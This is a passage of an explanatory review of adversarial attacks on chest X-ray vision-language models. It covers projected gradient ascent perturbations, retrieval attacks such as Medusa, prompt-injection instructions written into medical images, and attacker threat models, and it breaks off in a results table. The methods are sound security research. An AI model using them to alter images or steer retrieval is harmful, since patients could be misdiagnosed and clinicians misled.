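# Adversarial chest X-rays that look plausible and mislead medical vision-language models

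## Vision-language models that read chest X-rays, and how images mislead them

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that takes an image and text and either produces text or scores how well the two match. Several now draft reports on chest X-rays, answer questions about them, or find similar earlier cases. These models work from the image's pixel values, which an attacker can change too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the model report a disease that isn't there or miss a real one.

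Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, traces the discovery of adversarial examples to two groups working around 2013. One of them, led by Christian Szegedy, found that imperceptible changes to photographs consistently caused misclassifications, and gave the altered images that name. The early work mostly concerned classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. Medical vision-language models also write free text, and some search through old cases first, so an attacker has more parts of the system to attack.

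### Matching models and answering models

A matching model has an image encoder, which turns a radiograph into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a sentence or report into a list of the same length. Each list gives a direction in a shared space. The cosine of the angle between two directions, called their cosine similarity, measures how well the image and text match. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

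Training determines where images and text lie in the embedding space. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained *BiomedCLIP* on 15 million figures and their captions from 4.4 million scientific articles. They adjusted both encoders so that each figure had a high cosine similarity with its own caption and a low one with other captions. On 725,739 held-out pairs, the correct match ranked first more than 56% of the time and in the top five more than 77% of the time. BiomedCLIP does not generate text, so to classify an X-ray, a user writes a short phrase for each candidate diagnosis and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's.

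Li, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LLaVA-Med*, built an answering model, which writes text. They connected an image encoder to a 7-billion-parameter language model through a linear projection, a learned matrix that converts the encoder's output into vectors like those the language model normally receives for words. They first trained only this matrix, on 600,000 image-caption pairs. Then they trained the matrix and the language model together, on conversations that OpenAI's GPT-4 had written from captions alone. They kept the image encoder's weights fixed throughout.

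MedGemma, Google's collection of open medical models, has much the same layout. In the 4-billion-parameter version, according to *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025), the encoder takes in 896 × 896 pixels and passes 256 image tokens to the language model, where they occupy the place of words. Google did retrain the encoder. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists over 33 million medical image-text pairs for this step, among them 231,483 chest X-ray examples from MIMIC-CXR, a large research collection of radiographs with their reports. Google also published the encoder separately, as MedSigLIP, for matching and retrieval, and apart from an adjustment for lower resolution its weights are the same. A matching model and an answering model can therefore share one image encoder, and an image that upsets the encoder may upset both. (A newer version adds the comparison of one patient's X-rays over time,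 as the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes.)

Altering an image can change a model's answer only if the answer depends on the image, and some answers don't. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) kept the question fixed and swapped in another patient's radiograph. LLaVA-Med answered "Yes" to all 2,513 yes-or-no questions that it answered, regardless of the image. MedGemma 1.5 did use the image, changing 53.5% of its correct answers when the new radiograph had the opposite label and about 24% when it had the same label. An attack designed to make LLaVA-Med answer "Yes" to such questions would therefore have a near-perfect success rate even if it left the image unchanged. The models also make many errors on unaltered images. On 200 balanced cases, they scored between 50% and 73%, while two radiologists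 scored 86% and 82%. An attack's success rate therefore means little without the model's error rate on unaltered images.

### One radiograph through a retrieval system

In retrieval-augmented generation, the model receives cases similar to the query from a knowledge base of stored images and reports, then writes its answer. *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (Samanta, 2026) describes a small system that uses 2,696 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, each paired with the "impression", the short conclusion at the end of a radiology report.

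Suppose the query is Samanta's own example, a radiograph with mild atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue) at both lung bases. The image encoder turns it into a vector of 512 numbers, which the system scales to length 1 so that cosine similarity is just a sum of products. The system computes this sum for the query against every stored image and fetches the impressions for the k images with the highest scores. Here k is three, and all three impressions mention atelectasis at the bases. A language model, or a simpler summarising program, drafts a new impression from them, with a case number after each sentence. If the highest score falls below a threshold, the system does not draft one.

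Another design, from *Multi-task Cross-modal Learning for Chest X-ray Image Retrieval* (2026), stores the average of an image's embedding and its report's embedding, so either an image or a text can serve as the query.

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Medusa*, put the general scheme into symbols. Write x for the query image, ψ for the image encoder and k₁, …, k_N for the stored embeddings. Then:

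- e = ψ(x) is the query's embedding;
- K is the set of stored items with the k highest values of cos(e, k_j);
- y, the answer, comes from a generator G that receives K and the query.

A change in the image x can affect the draft y by two routes. It can change e and therefore the retrieved reports K, so that the generator works from the wrong reports. If the generator also receives the image, the change can affect it directly. In Samanta's system, the draft depends only on the retrieved impressions, so only the first route exists.

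*When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm the wrong reports can do with no attacker present. The researchers used BiomedCLIP to retrieve three reports for each of 100 X-ray studies and gave them to LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose answering model. They scored the results with clinical F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a report for naming the findings that are present and no others. The model scored 0.201 without retrieval, 0.402 with the retrieved reports, and 0.043 with deliberately mismatched reports. LLaVA-1.5 largely copied the reports it was given. Under ordinary retrieval, 95% of its reports contained a run of eight words that appeared in a retrieved report but not in the patient's true one, and under mismatched retrieval all of them did. The copying put one patient's catheter or surgical history into another patient's report.

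This was a pilot with a pool of only 400 stored studies, and its generator had no radiology training and missed most findings under every condition. A specialised model might copy less from retrieved reports. But in a system built like this one, an attacker who controls what the retriever fetches controls most of the report's content. Retrieval also returned abnormal cases without any tampering. It did so for 24 of 28 X-rays with no labelled disease, because the similarity score tracks anatomy and the manner of exposure more than disease. A normal film that retrieves a pneumonia report is therefore not evidence of tampering.

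### What counts as an adversarial example

The term "adversarial example" has no agreed definition. Goodfellow, who coined it while helping to write Szegedy's paper, prefers to use it for any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. The input need not be a slightly changed image, or even a changed version of an existing one. He judges errors against correct behaviour rather than human perception, since people make mistakes too. He also includes inputs that fail to mislead the model, because otherwise an error rate on adversarial examples would be meaningless.

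For altered radiographs a narrower definition is more useful. Let x be the original image and x′ the version that reaches the model. Then x′ is a (successful) adversarial example if

- somebody has changed x into x′ in order to mislead;
- the correct reading of x′ is the same as the correct reading of x;
- the model's output on x′ differs in clinical content from its output on x, and is wrong.

"Output" means the list of retrieved reports if the target is a retriever, and the answer if the target is an answering model. An answer that is only reworded does not count as a different output. "Correct reading" means what a competent radiologist would report from the image, which may differ from the patient's actual condition.

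The second condition, that the correct reading has not changed, is harder to check. Researchers seldom ask radiologists to reread thousands of altered images. Instead, they cap the change to each pixel at a value so low that the reading presumably stays the same. Goodfellow acknowledges that the cap is a way to carry labels over from known images to new ones. He calls the resulting contest a toy game, good for basic research but remote from most real security problems. The condition is also imprecise in radiology, because specialists disagree about some unaltered films.

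The plainest case is a perturbed X-ray, which Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) demonstrate in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They trained a classifier to separate radiographs with pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) from radiographs with no finding, and it got 94.9% of unaltered test images right. They then altered each image by projected gradient ascent, which takes small steps towards the wrong label while capping the change to each pixel. Accuracy fell to 0%, with the model labelling every normal film as pneumothorax and every pneumothorax as normal. The images meet the definition, although the researchers themselves judged the changes "human-imperceptible" and report no reading by radiologists.

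The same team also pasted a conspicuous computed patch onto the X-rays. This too reduced accuracy to 0%, whereas a patch cut from a real image left it at 92.1%. An X-ray with the computed patch is still adversarial as long as the lungs stay readable around it, although nobody would take it for an ordinary radiograph. Looking plausible is a requirement beyond the definition of an adversarial image.

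In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions written into medical images could mislead a model. They used liver scans, endoscopies, skin photographs and tissue slides from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, but no chest X-rays. They added text telling the model to report a healthy organ, sometimes in very small or low-contrast letters, and ran 594 attacks on four models from 2024. Even without added text, the models missed between 17% and 41% of the tumours.

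| Model | Tumours missed, no added instruction | Tumours missed, with instruction | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

These figures combine results for instructions placed in the image being read, in the accompanying text, and in the image shown just before. Only an instruction in the image being read fits the definition, and it fits well because the tumour is still visible, a radiologist would disregard the lettering, and the model's report changes. This attack works very differently from a perturbation, since the model follows a written instruction, the attacker needs no gradient, and a reader who spots the text has found the attack. Low-contrast text worked about as well as bold text against GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well against both Claude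 models. Clusmann and colleagues also tested two remedies, a prompt that demanded ethical behaviour and a second copy of the model as supervisor. The ethical prompt cut successful injections against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. Neither remedy made the other three models less vulnerable. The study cannot show whether any of these results hold for the models of 2026.

Images of real patients with rare anatomy don't meet the definition of adversarial X-rays, although researchers have called them adversarial. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models with simple questions about 100 images of typical anatomy and 100 of unusual anatomy, across X-ray, ultrasound and other techniques. The unusual cases included hearts on the right side and kidneys fused into one. Mean accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on unusual anatomy. MedGemma 4B scored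 69.9% and 33.0%, while three medical students averaged 91.2% and 83.0%. The models mostly gave the textbook answer. When a patient had one fused kidney, they counted two in 96% of cases. Larger models did no better on the unusual images. Adding a hint to the prompt that rare variants might occur raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points for most of the models tested this way.

Mayer and colleagues call these images "natural adversarial anatomy", after an earlier phrase for ordinary photographs that are easy for people but hard for models. But nobody altered these images, so there is no original x from which to measure a change. A model that errs on a fused kidney has a weakness worth knowing about, but no attacker is involved. Goodfellow's broad definition would include a borderline case, in which someone searches for an unaltered image that fools the model. He counts his own photograph of an apple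 in a mesh bag as an adversarial example because he looked for a scene that would fool the model. By that reasoning, a genuine film would also count if a fraudster searched an archive for one that fools the model.

The last case is *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019), which trained neural networks to add lung cancers to three-dimensional CT scans or replace real ones with healthy tissue. Three radiologists read 70 tampered and 30 authentic scans. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had a fake cancer added, and found no cancer in 94% of those whose real cancer had been removed from the scan. Even after they learned of the tampering, they misdiagnosed 60% and 87% of these patients respectively. A cancer-screening model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been tampered with.

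Mirsky and colleagues also present the result as an adversarial attack on the model, which is reasonable if the model is judged against the patient's true condition. The edited scan does not meet the definition used here, because the edit changed the correct reading. The scan now shows a tumour, and a model that reports it has read the image properly. This distinction matters more for choosing remedies than for assigning blame. A radiologist who rereads a perturbed X-ray can catch the model's mistake, but a second reader of a CT-GAN scan will probably make the same mistake as the model.

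### Who could alter an image, and why

The query image is the easiest way to attack the system, which accepts whatever radiograph a patient, doctor or clinic submits. Shang and colleagues assume an attacker who can upload any picture but cannot change the service's own instructions to the model. Clusmann and colleagues also consider third parties, such as an outside imaging centre that supplies scans on an unprotected disc, or the maker of a malicious browser extension that changes what a hospital sends to an external model provider.

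An attacker could also plant or alter an entry in the knowledge base. This can affect the reports of every patient whose X-ray retrieves that entry, whereas a doctored query harms only one patient's report. Shang and colleagues mention this kind of attack only briefly, when discussing earlier work on poisoned collections, and note that medical collections often contain semi-curated or crowd-sourced material.

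An attacker could also tamper with X-rays at the hospital's image store, the server that receives scans from the machines and sends them to radiologists (called a PACS, or picture archiving and communication system). In 2019 or earlier, Mirsky and colleagues did a quick search and found 1,849 medical-image servers and 842 PACS servers exposed to the internet. In a penetration test, they hid a device on a working hospital's network and intercepted and manipulated CT scans. An attacker in this position changes the image for both the doctor and the model, so an altered X-ray would have to escape a radiologist's notice.

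Most motives proposed in the literature are financial. Finlayson and colleagues expect insurers to require a model's confirmation before they pay for a procedure, which a clinic could obtain by altering borderline images. An insurer could erase mild disease from the record to avoid paying. A drug company could alter its trial images so that a model measures the tumours as smaller. Shang and colleagues suggest that a patient might fabricate evidence of a misdiagnosis to sue or to claim on medical insurance. Mirsky and colleagues also consider blackmail, sabotaging research, frightening a candidate out of an election, and murder.

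These motives may not require an adversarial image. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons should give at least one example of a real system with a plausible attacker. A dishonest clinic could instead submit a sick patient's X-ray under a healthy patient's name. Finlayson and colleagues answer that radiographs are nearly as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer can compare a new film with the patient's old ones and with everything submitted before. That check would catch a borrowed X-ray but not a perturbed one. Their argument is reasonable if insurers run such checks. The malpractice scenario seems weaker, because the hospital could expose the fraud by comparing the image in the complaint with the one in its archive.

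None of these works reports a real crime committed with an adversarial medical image. Finlayson and colleagues label their scenarios "Hypothetical examples". They cite a real fraud, in which a Florida dermatologist went to prison for thousands of needless operations, but it involved no manipulated images. Clusmann and colleagues ran their attacks entirely in simulation, and the hospital intrusion by Mirsky and colleagues was a test.

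### White-box and black-box access

An attacker's options depend on what they know about the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. An attacker with black-box access has neither weights nor gradients. Goodfellow complains that papers use "black box" loosely, and the term covers very different situations. The attacker may or may not know the model's architecture, may or may not be able to send it test images, and may see a full set of probabilities or only the final label.

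The usual black-box method is transfer, in which the attacker makes the image using a surrogate model they have access to and hopes that it also fools the target. Against the pneumothorax classifier of Finlayson and colleagues, transferred images reduced accuracy from 94.9% to 15.1%, while white-box images reduced it to 0%. Their surrogate had the same architecture as the target, an assumption that favors the attacker. Shang and colleagues assume less access. Their attacker does not have the system's weights but can query it and knows roughly how it works, including that it probably uses a medical relative of CLIP, the general image-text model from which BiomedCLIP descends.

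White-box and black-box access can overlap in medical systems because some components are public models. Anyone can download MedGemma, MedSigLIP and BiomedCLIP. If a hospital builds a private retrieval service on an unmodified BiomedCLIP encoder, an outsider who guesses which encoder it uses has white-box access to the part that determines what the service retrieves, even though the knowledge base and language model remain hidden. If the hospital fine-tuned the encoder on its own X-rays, the attacker would no longer have the exact weights but could still use the public version as a close surrogate.

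## How projected gradient ascent alters a radiograph

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate whether slightly brightening each pixel of an X-ray would help or hinder the attack. In projected gradient ascent, the attacker changes each pixel slightly in the direction that helps, recalculates, and repeats, keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. Papers call the method PGD, for projected gradient descent, because increasing a quantity is the same as decreasing its negative.

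The whole method is one rule, which the attacker applies over and over:

x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇L))

Here x is the current image, and the arrow means that the result on the right replaces it.

### The parts of the rule

L is the objective, a number that is high when the attack is working. Against a classifier, it is usually the cross-entropy loss of the right answer, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. Raising L therefore lowers the model's confidence in the right answer. If a film shows a pneumothorax, the loss is about 0.11 when the model gives pneumothorax a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1.

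∇L is the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per pixel. Each slope measures how fast the loss L rises as that pixel gets brighter and the others stay the same. Software finds all the slopes in a single backward pass through the network, using backpropagation. Developers also use backpropagation in training, where they adjust the weights to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) omits the weights from its formulas because they stay fixed.

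The sign function turns every positive slope into +1 and every negative slope into −1, which discards the information about which pixels matter most. Because the perturbation budget ε caps each pixel separately, moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move, so even pixels with tiny slopes are worth moving. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give a more practical reason for using signs: they make it easier to choose the step size α, the amount by which each pixel moves in one step. Kurakin and colleagues set α to one grey level out of 255.

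Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed range after each step. With a cap on each pixel, the projection moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to the nearest edge of its range. A second limit keeps pixel values between 0 and 255 so that the result is a valid image.

Suppose a pixel starts at grey level 100, the budget is 4/255 and the step is one grey level. The pixel can take any value from 96 to 104. If its slope stays positive, it reaches 104 in four steps. A fifth step would take it to 105, but the projection returns it to 104. If the slope then turns negative because the other pixels have changed, the next step lowers it to 103. A pixel in the black border that starts at 0 can only go up, to 4 at most.

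An attacker can estimate the gradient that the rule needs without the model's weights. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a black-box version in which the attacker measures L with a faint random pattern added to the image, measures it again with the same pattern subtracted from the original image, and compares the two values. Averaging the results over many patterns approximates the gradient. This works only if the attacker can measure L from outside the model, and it takes two measurements per pattern at every step.

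### Away from the right answer, or towards a wrong one

In an untargeted attack, L is the loss of the right answer, and any wrong answer counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong answer, and L is the logarithm of its probability. Raising L is then the same as lowering the wrong answer's loss, so published formulas for targeted attacks often change the plus sign to a minus and leave the rest of the rule the same.

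Kurakin and colleagues added a targeted version of the attack because untargeted attacks on a classifier with many classes produced uninteresting mistakes, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They altered each image to push the model toward the class to which it had given the lowest probability. With only two classes, such as "pneumothorax" and "no finding", targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal, because any probability that one class loses goes to the other.

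In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) point out that when a classifier has many labels, confusing diseases that often occur together, such as infiltration and atelectasis, does less harm than confusing diseases that rarely do, such as infiltration and pneumothorax. They counted how often each pair of labels appeared together in a large public collection, then targeted the labels least likely to accompany the model's original top choice. Their target was a list of numbers, one for each label, and the update rule needed no other change.

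The objective L doesn't have to involve a diagnosis. To attack an image encoder, Yang and colleagues use the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and a target embedding, and *Light-weight Fine-tuning Method for Defending Adversarial Noise* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses the match between the image's embedding and that of another image. Against a model that writes text, L can be the probability of the words in a chosen answer.

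### Why a few grey levels are enough

A change too faint to see can reverse a diagnosis. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this using a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results.

Take an X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels, which makes 50,176 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Let every weight have size 0.001, some positive and some negative, and let the budget ε be 4/255, or about 0.0157. If the attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by ε, every pixel pushes the score the same way. Each push is tiny, 0.0157 × 0.001, but there are 50,176 of them:

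0.0157 × 0.001 × 50,176 ≈ 0.79

In general the score moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels.

If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel goes up or down by the same ε, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The net change in the score is typically the effect of changing one pixel times the square root of the number of pixels. The square root of 50,176 is 224, so the score moves by about 0.0035, 224 times less than the aligned change. Both altered images change every pixel by the same amount and differ only in which pixels go up and which go down.

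If the score is the log-odds of pneumonia, as in logistic regression, an increase of 0.79 would raise a model's probability of pneumonia from 40% for the original film to 59% for the aligned version. The probability for the randomly altered version would be 40.1%.

The result depends on the weights, which are invented for this example. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the effect grows with the number of pixels even when the change to each pixel stays the same. At 896 × 896 pixels, with weights of the same size, the aligned change would move the score by over 12. But a model trained on larger images may well have smaller weights, so larger images are not necessarily easier to attack.

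*Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh, 2018) used 200 test films to try ten attacks on two networks that classified chest X-rays as "disease" or "non-disease". Before the attacks, the networks were only 70% and 73% accurate. Five gradient-based attacks, including PGD, reduced accuracy to 0% or 1%. Random noise reduced it only to 32% and 30%, even though the software kept strengthening the noise until the model misclassified the film, and most of the noisy films looked obviously altered. Blurring reduced accuracy to 4% and 6%, but the blur was also usually easy to see.

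An attack that changed only one pixel failed on every film. Taghanaki and colleagues suspect that such attacks need colour images. A simpler explanation may be that one pixel has too little effect. In the linear example, turning a pixel from black to white would move the score by only 0.001, so a strong attack has to change many pixels.

### Where the linear picture fails

If a deep network were linear, one step would be enough, because the slopes would be the same everywhere. The attacker could compute them once and move every pixel by the full budget. Goodfellow and colleagues call this the fast gradient sign method, and they thought it worked because networks are "too linear" to resist it. Many networks do use piecewise linear components. A common one, the ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged.

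A network made of such blocks is linear only within small regions. When the image crosses into another region, some blocks switch on or off and the slopes change. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a way to find every such crossing on a straight line between two images. They found many crossings along the path of the one-step attack and concluded that the central assumption of the linear explanation was false for several networks. The arithmetic about many small aligned pushes still holds, but the pattern that works best at the original image may not work best four grey levels away.

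Mądry and colleagues found that the larger the perturbation, the less it resembled the original gradient, and some successful perturbations even pointed partly against it. An attacker who followed only the original gradient would have missed these.

The remedy is to take short steps and recompute the slopes after each. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes PGD as treating the loss as linear around the current image at every iteration. Taking many short steps and updating the slopes each time usually raises the loss more than taking one long step in a fixed direction.

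How much the extra steps help depends on the model and the budget. Against an ordinary network for handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues found that one step was devastating, cutting accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4% (with a very large budget, 0.3 of the full range). The difference showed on a network that they had trained to resist attacks, which sorted small colour photographs into ten classes:

| Attack on the hardened network | Accuracy |
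|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Someone who tested this network with the one-step method alone would have overstated its accuracy under attack by ten percentage points.

Repeating the step also alters the image less crudely. Kurakin and colleagues compared one-step and iterated methods on 50,000 photographs. When larger pixel changes were allowed, the one-step method mostly added stronger noise, which eventually made the picture unrecognisable to people as well. The iterated methods produced finer patterns that left the picture recognisable and fooled the classifier more often.

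### From one step to chest X-ray classifiers

Szegedy's group had used a slow, general-purpose optimiser. The one-step method of 2014 needed only one backward pass, so researchers could attack whole datasets or produce altered images fast enough to train on them. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step and clipped the image each time, which is already the rule given at the start of this section. They called this the basic iterative method.

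Mądry and colleagues instead started from a random point inside the budget and often repeated the search from other points. Their larger contribution was to state the problem clearly. An attacker looks for the allowed perturbation δ that maximizes the loss, and a defender looks for weights that keep that maximum small. They proposed PGD as the standard test for any attack that relies on gradients, and it is now largely used that way.

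Within a year, in April 2018, Finlayson and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays. They ran 20 iterations against their pneumothorax classifier with a budget of 0.02, which is about five grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The classifier's average confidence was 100.0% in its wrong answers on the altered films, compared with 96.1% in its answers on unaltered ones. Confidence rose because the rule doesn't stop when the label flips, so L can keep rising until the last step.

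Taghanaki and colleagues followed in July 2018 with the comparison described above. Their software looked for the smallest change that would flip the label, so the models' confidence in the wrong answer was only about 50% to 55%. This may also explain why their images transferred less well, since an image that barely crosses one model's decision boundary can easily fall short of another's. PGD images made on one of their networks left the other with 43% to 58% accuracy, compared with 15.1% for Finlayson and colleagues, whose surrogate shared the target's architecture.

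By 2021 there were at least 16 peer-reviewed papers on attacking chest X-ray classifiers, according to the review by Ghamizi and colleagues. Each used a single chest X-ray dataset, and nine covered only two-class problems. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes the field as still dominated by attacks that change pixel values directly.

### When the attack fails

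A successful attack proves that a misleading version of the image exists within the perturbation budget. If the attack fails, such a version may still exist, because projected gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, where any small change to the image would lower the objective. The method provides no way to tell whether a higher maximum exists.

To test how serious this problem is, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The searches ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar values of L. This is good evidence that one run usually gets about as high as gradient methods can, though they say it "does not preclude" isolated maxima with much larger values. Using more steps and starting points did strengthen the attack. Accuracy on their hardened digit network was 93.2% under 40 steps from one starting point and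 89.3% under 100 steps from 20 starting points. These experiments used small pictures with ten classes, and radiographs may behave differently.

Results from Ghamizi and colleagues show that PGD can miss the strongest attack on a chest X-ray. They dispute earlier claims of 100% success, because under a white-box PGD attack one of their models still ranked a correct disease first for 13.78% of films. When they aimed the attack at rare label combinations, the same model's score fell to 2.69%. If both attacks had the same budget, the first, untargeted attack should have done at least as well, since an image that produces a chosen wrong answer also counts as an untargeted success. In another test, accuracy rose from 3.84% to 8.06% as the budget grew, even though a larger budget can't weaken the best possible attack, because it still allows every earlier image. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that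 25 steps were too few to search the larger space.

In the same study, a model trained on three datasets combined scored 4.78% under white-box attack but only about 2.4% on images made to fool other models. This is odd, because an attacker with the weights should never do worse than one without them. For most of the other models, the score hardly depended on which network the attacker had used. Perhaps the models also score badly by this measure on unaltered films, in which case the scores are weak evidence about attacks. The study gives good reason to doubt that every chest X-ray classifier fails on every film, but it doesn't establish how many would survive a thorough search.

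An attack can also fail because the slopes are missing or misleading. Suppose a hospital's software rounds each pixel to one of a few grey levels before the model receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so its slope is zero and doesn't show which way to change the pixel, although a slightly larger change might still fool the model. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) describes defences that use this effect, known as obfuscated gradients, and others that add randomness to make the attacker's estimate of the slopes wrong. Finlayson and colleagues note that attackers quickly broke a series of promising defences of this kind. A model that resists PGD may therefore be robust, or its slopes may only be obscured, and a tester has to try other attacks to find out which.

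## Attacks on what the image encoder retrieves

In a system that retrieves earlier cases, an attacker can use projected gradient ascent to increase the similarity between an X-ray's embedding and those of the wrong reports, so that the system retrieves those reports. An objective based on this similarity is called a retrieval loss.

An attacker who tampers with an image in the knowledge base knows much less than one who alters a query, although papers often discuss the two attacks together. Altering a query means knowing exactly which film the system will search with, but the queries that search a tampered knowledge base may arrive months later, from patients who have not yet had an X-ray.

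### Pulling a query towards false reports

Medusa, an attack by Shang and colleagues, alters the query. It targets systems that use a matching model such as BiomedCLIP to compare the query image directly with stored reports. The attacker starts with the patient's true report and a set of false ones. For a normal film, the false reports describe a disease the patient doesn't have.

For each report, the attacker takes the cosine similarity between the report and the altered image, divides it by a constant τ, called the temperature, and raises e to the result. Call this number the report's weight. The loss is

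L = −log( F / (F + T) )

where F is the sum of the weights of the false reports and T is the weight of the true one. The fraction in the brackets is the false reports' share of the total weight. Lowering L raises the share, so the attacker uses the update rule of the previous section with the sign reversed.

Medusa's formula is nearly the same as InfoNCE, a loss that developers use to train matching models, but its numerator holds the weight of the false reports instead of the weight of the image's own caption.

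For example, with one false report and a temperature of 0.07, the value in the Medusa experiments, an image might have a similarity of 0.25 to the false report and 0.30 to the true one. The weights are then about 35.6 and 72.7, so the false report's share is 35.6 / 108.3, or 0.33, and the loss is 1.11. If a change to the pixels swaps the two similarities, the share rises to 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.40.

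Such a small swap matters because the temperature is low. At a temperature of 1, the same swap would move the share only from 0.49 to 0.51. The temperature does not affect which report is closer to the image, but it determines how fast the loss changes. The slope of L with respect to either similarity has size (1 − share)/τ, which is 9.6 before the swap and 4.7 after it. This size hardly matters for an attack on one model, since the update rule keeps only the signs of the slopes. But if an attacker adds up the slopes from several models, the models in which the true report is still closer to the image have more influence.

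A low loss doesn't guarantee that the system will retrieve a false report. If five false reports each score 0.25 and the true one scores 0.30, the false reports have a combined share of 0.71, but the true report is still the closest. The knowledge base also doesn't contain the patient's own report, because the test images came from outside it. The retriever compares the query with 2,000 stored reports, half of them normal. The altered image has to score higher with disease reports than with all the normal ones, but the loss pushes it away from normal reports only to the extent that they resemble the patient's true report.

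### Attacking an encoder the attacker doesn't have

Medusa is designed for an attacker who lacks the target encoder's weights. The attacker averages the loss over several surrogate models and relies on the attack transferring to the target. Shang and colleagues used as surrogates three medical matching models (MGVLA, MedCLIP and LoVT) and a general one, CLIP.

An image can fool all the surrogates for reasons specific to each one and still fail on the target. To discourage this, Medusa adds a penalty that grows with the disagreement between the surrogates' gradients. The idea comes from invariant risk minimisation, a method for learning patterns that hold across several environments, with each surrogate here treated as an environment. Medusa also splits the surrogates into two groups, optimises the image on one group and then refines it on the other.

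The paper is inconsistent about which models served as surrogates. One passage lists the four above, a fixed set separate from the targets. Another says three models took turns as the target, with the other two as surrogates. In both descriptions the attacker lacks the target's weights, but it is hard to tell how closely the surrogates resembled the target in each test.

Shang and colleagues attacked three medical matching models, PMC-CLIP, MONET and BiomedCLIP. Each model fetched five reports per query, and either LLaVA-Med or the general-purpose LLaVA then wrote a report. The researchers altered 100 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR that the system had consistently classified as normal, to try to make it report pneumonia in one task and edema (fluid in the lungs) in the other.

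A hospital would have a reason to use retrieval, because it made LLaVA-Med more accurate on unaltered cases in the pneumonia task. Accuracy rose from 72.1% without retrieval to 78.4% with PMC-CLIP, 81.9% with BiomedCLIP and 85.4% with MONET.

An attack counted as a success if DeepSeek, a language model, judged that the finished report gave definite signs of the disease. To check DeepSeek's judgments, three annotators with medical training labelled 500 reports, half of them normal, and DeepSeek agreed with the majority label on 96.6% of them. Based on its precision and recall, it misread about 6 of the 250 normal reports as showing disease and about 11 of the 250 reports showing disease as normal. These errors could shift a success rate by a few percentage points, but they couldn't account for a rate of 60% or 90%.

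The judge's question was lenient, however, so a report could count as a success even if no doctor would trust it. A careful reader might catch the errors in two of the published examples. In one, the system reports pneumonia in both lungs and then states that the lungs are clear. In the other, it reports a pacemaker and an old shoulder fracture that its report on the unaltered film didn't mention. LLaVA probably copied these findings from another patient's report, as Idoko and colleagues found it does when retrieval goes wrong.

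### Does Medusa succeed more than 90% of the time?

The paper's abstract claims an average success rate of over 90% "under appropriate parameter configuration". The results for the pneumonia task with LLaVA-Med show what that condition involves:

| Perturbation budget | PMC-CLIP | MONET | BiomedCLIP | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 98% | 14% | 48% | 53% |
| 4/255 | 95% | 35% | 53% | 61% |
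| 8/255 | 98% | 63% | 66% | 76% |
| 16/255 | 98% | 57% | 76% | 77% |
| 32/255 | 99% | 87% | 93% | 93% |

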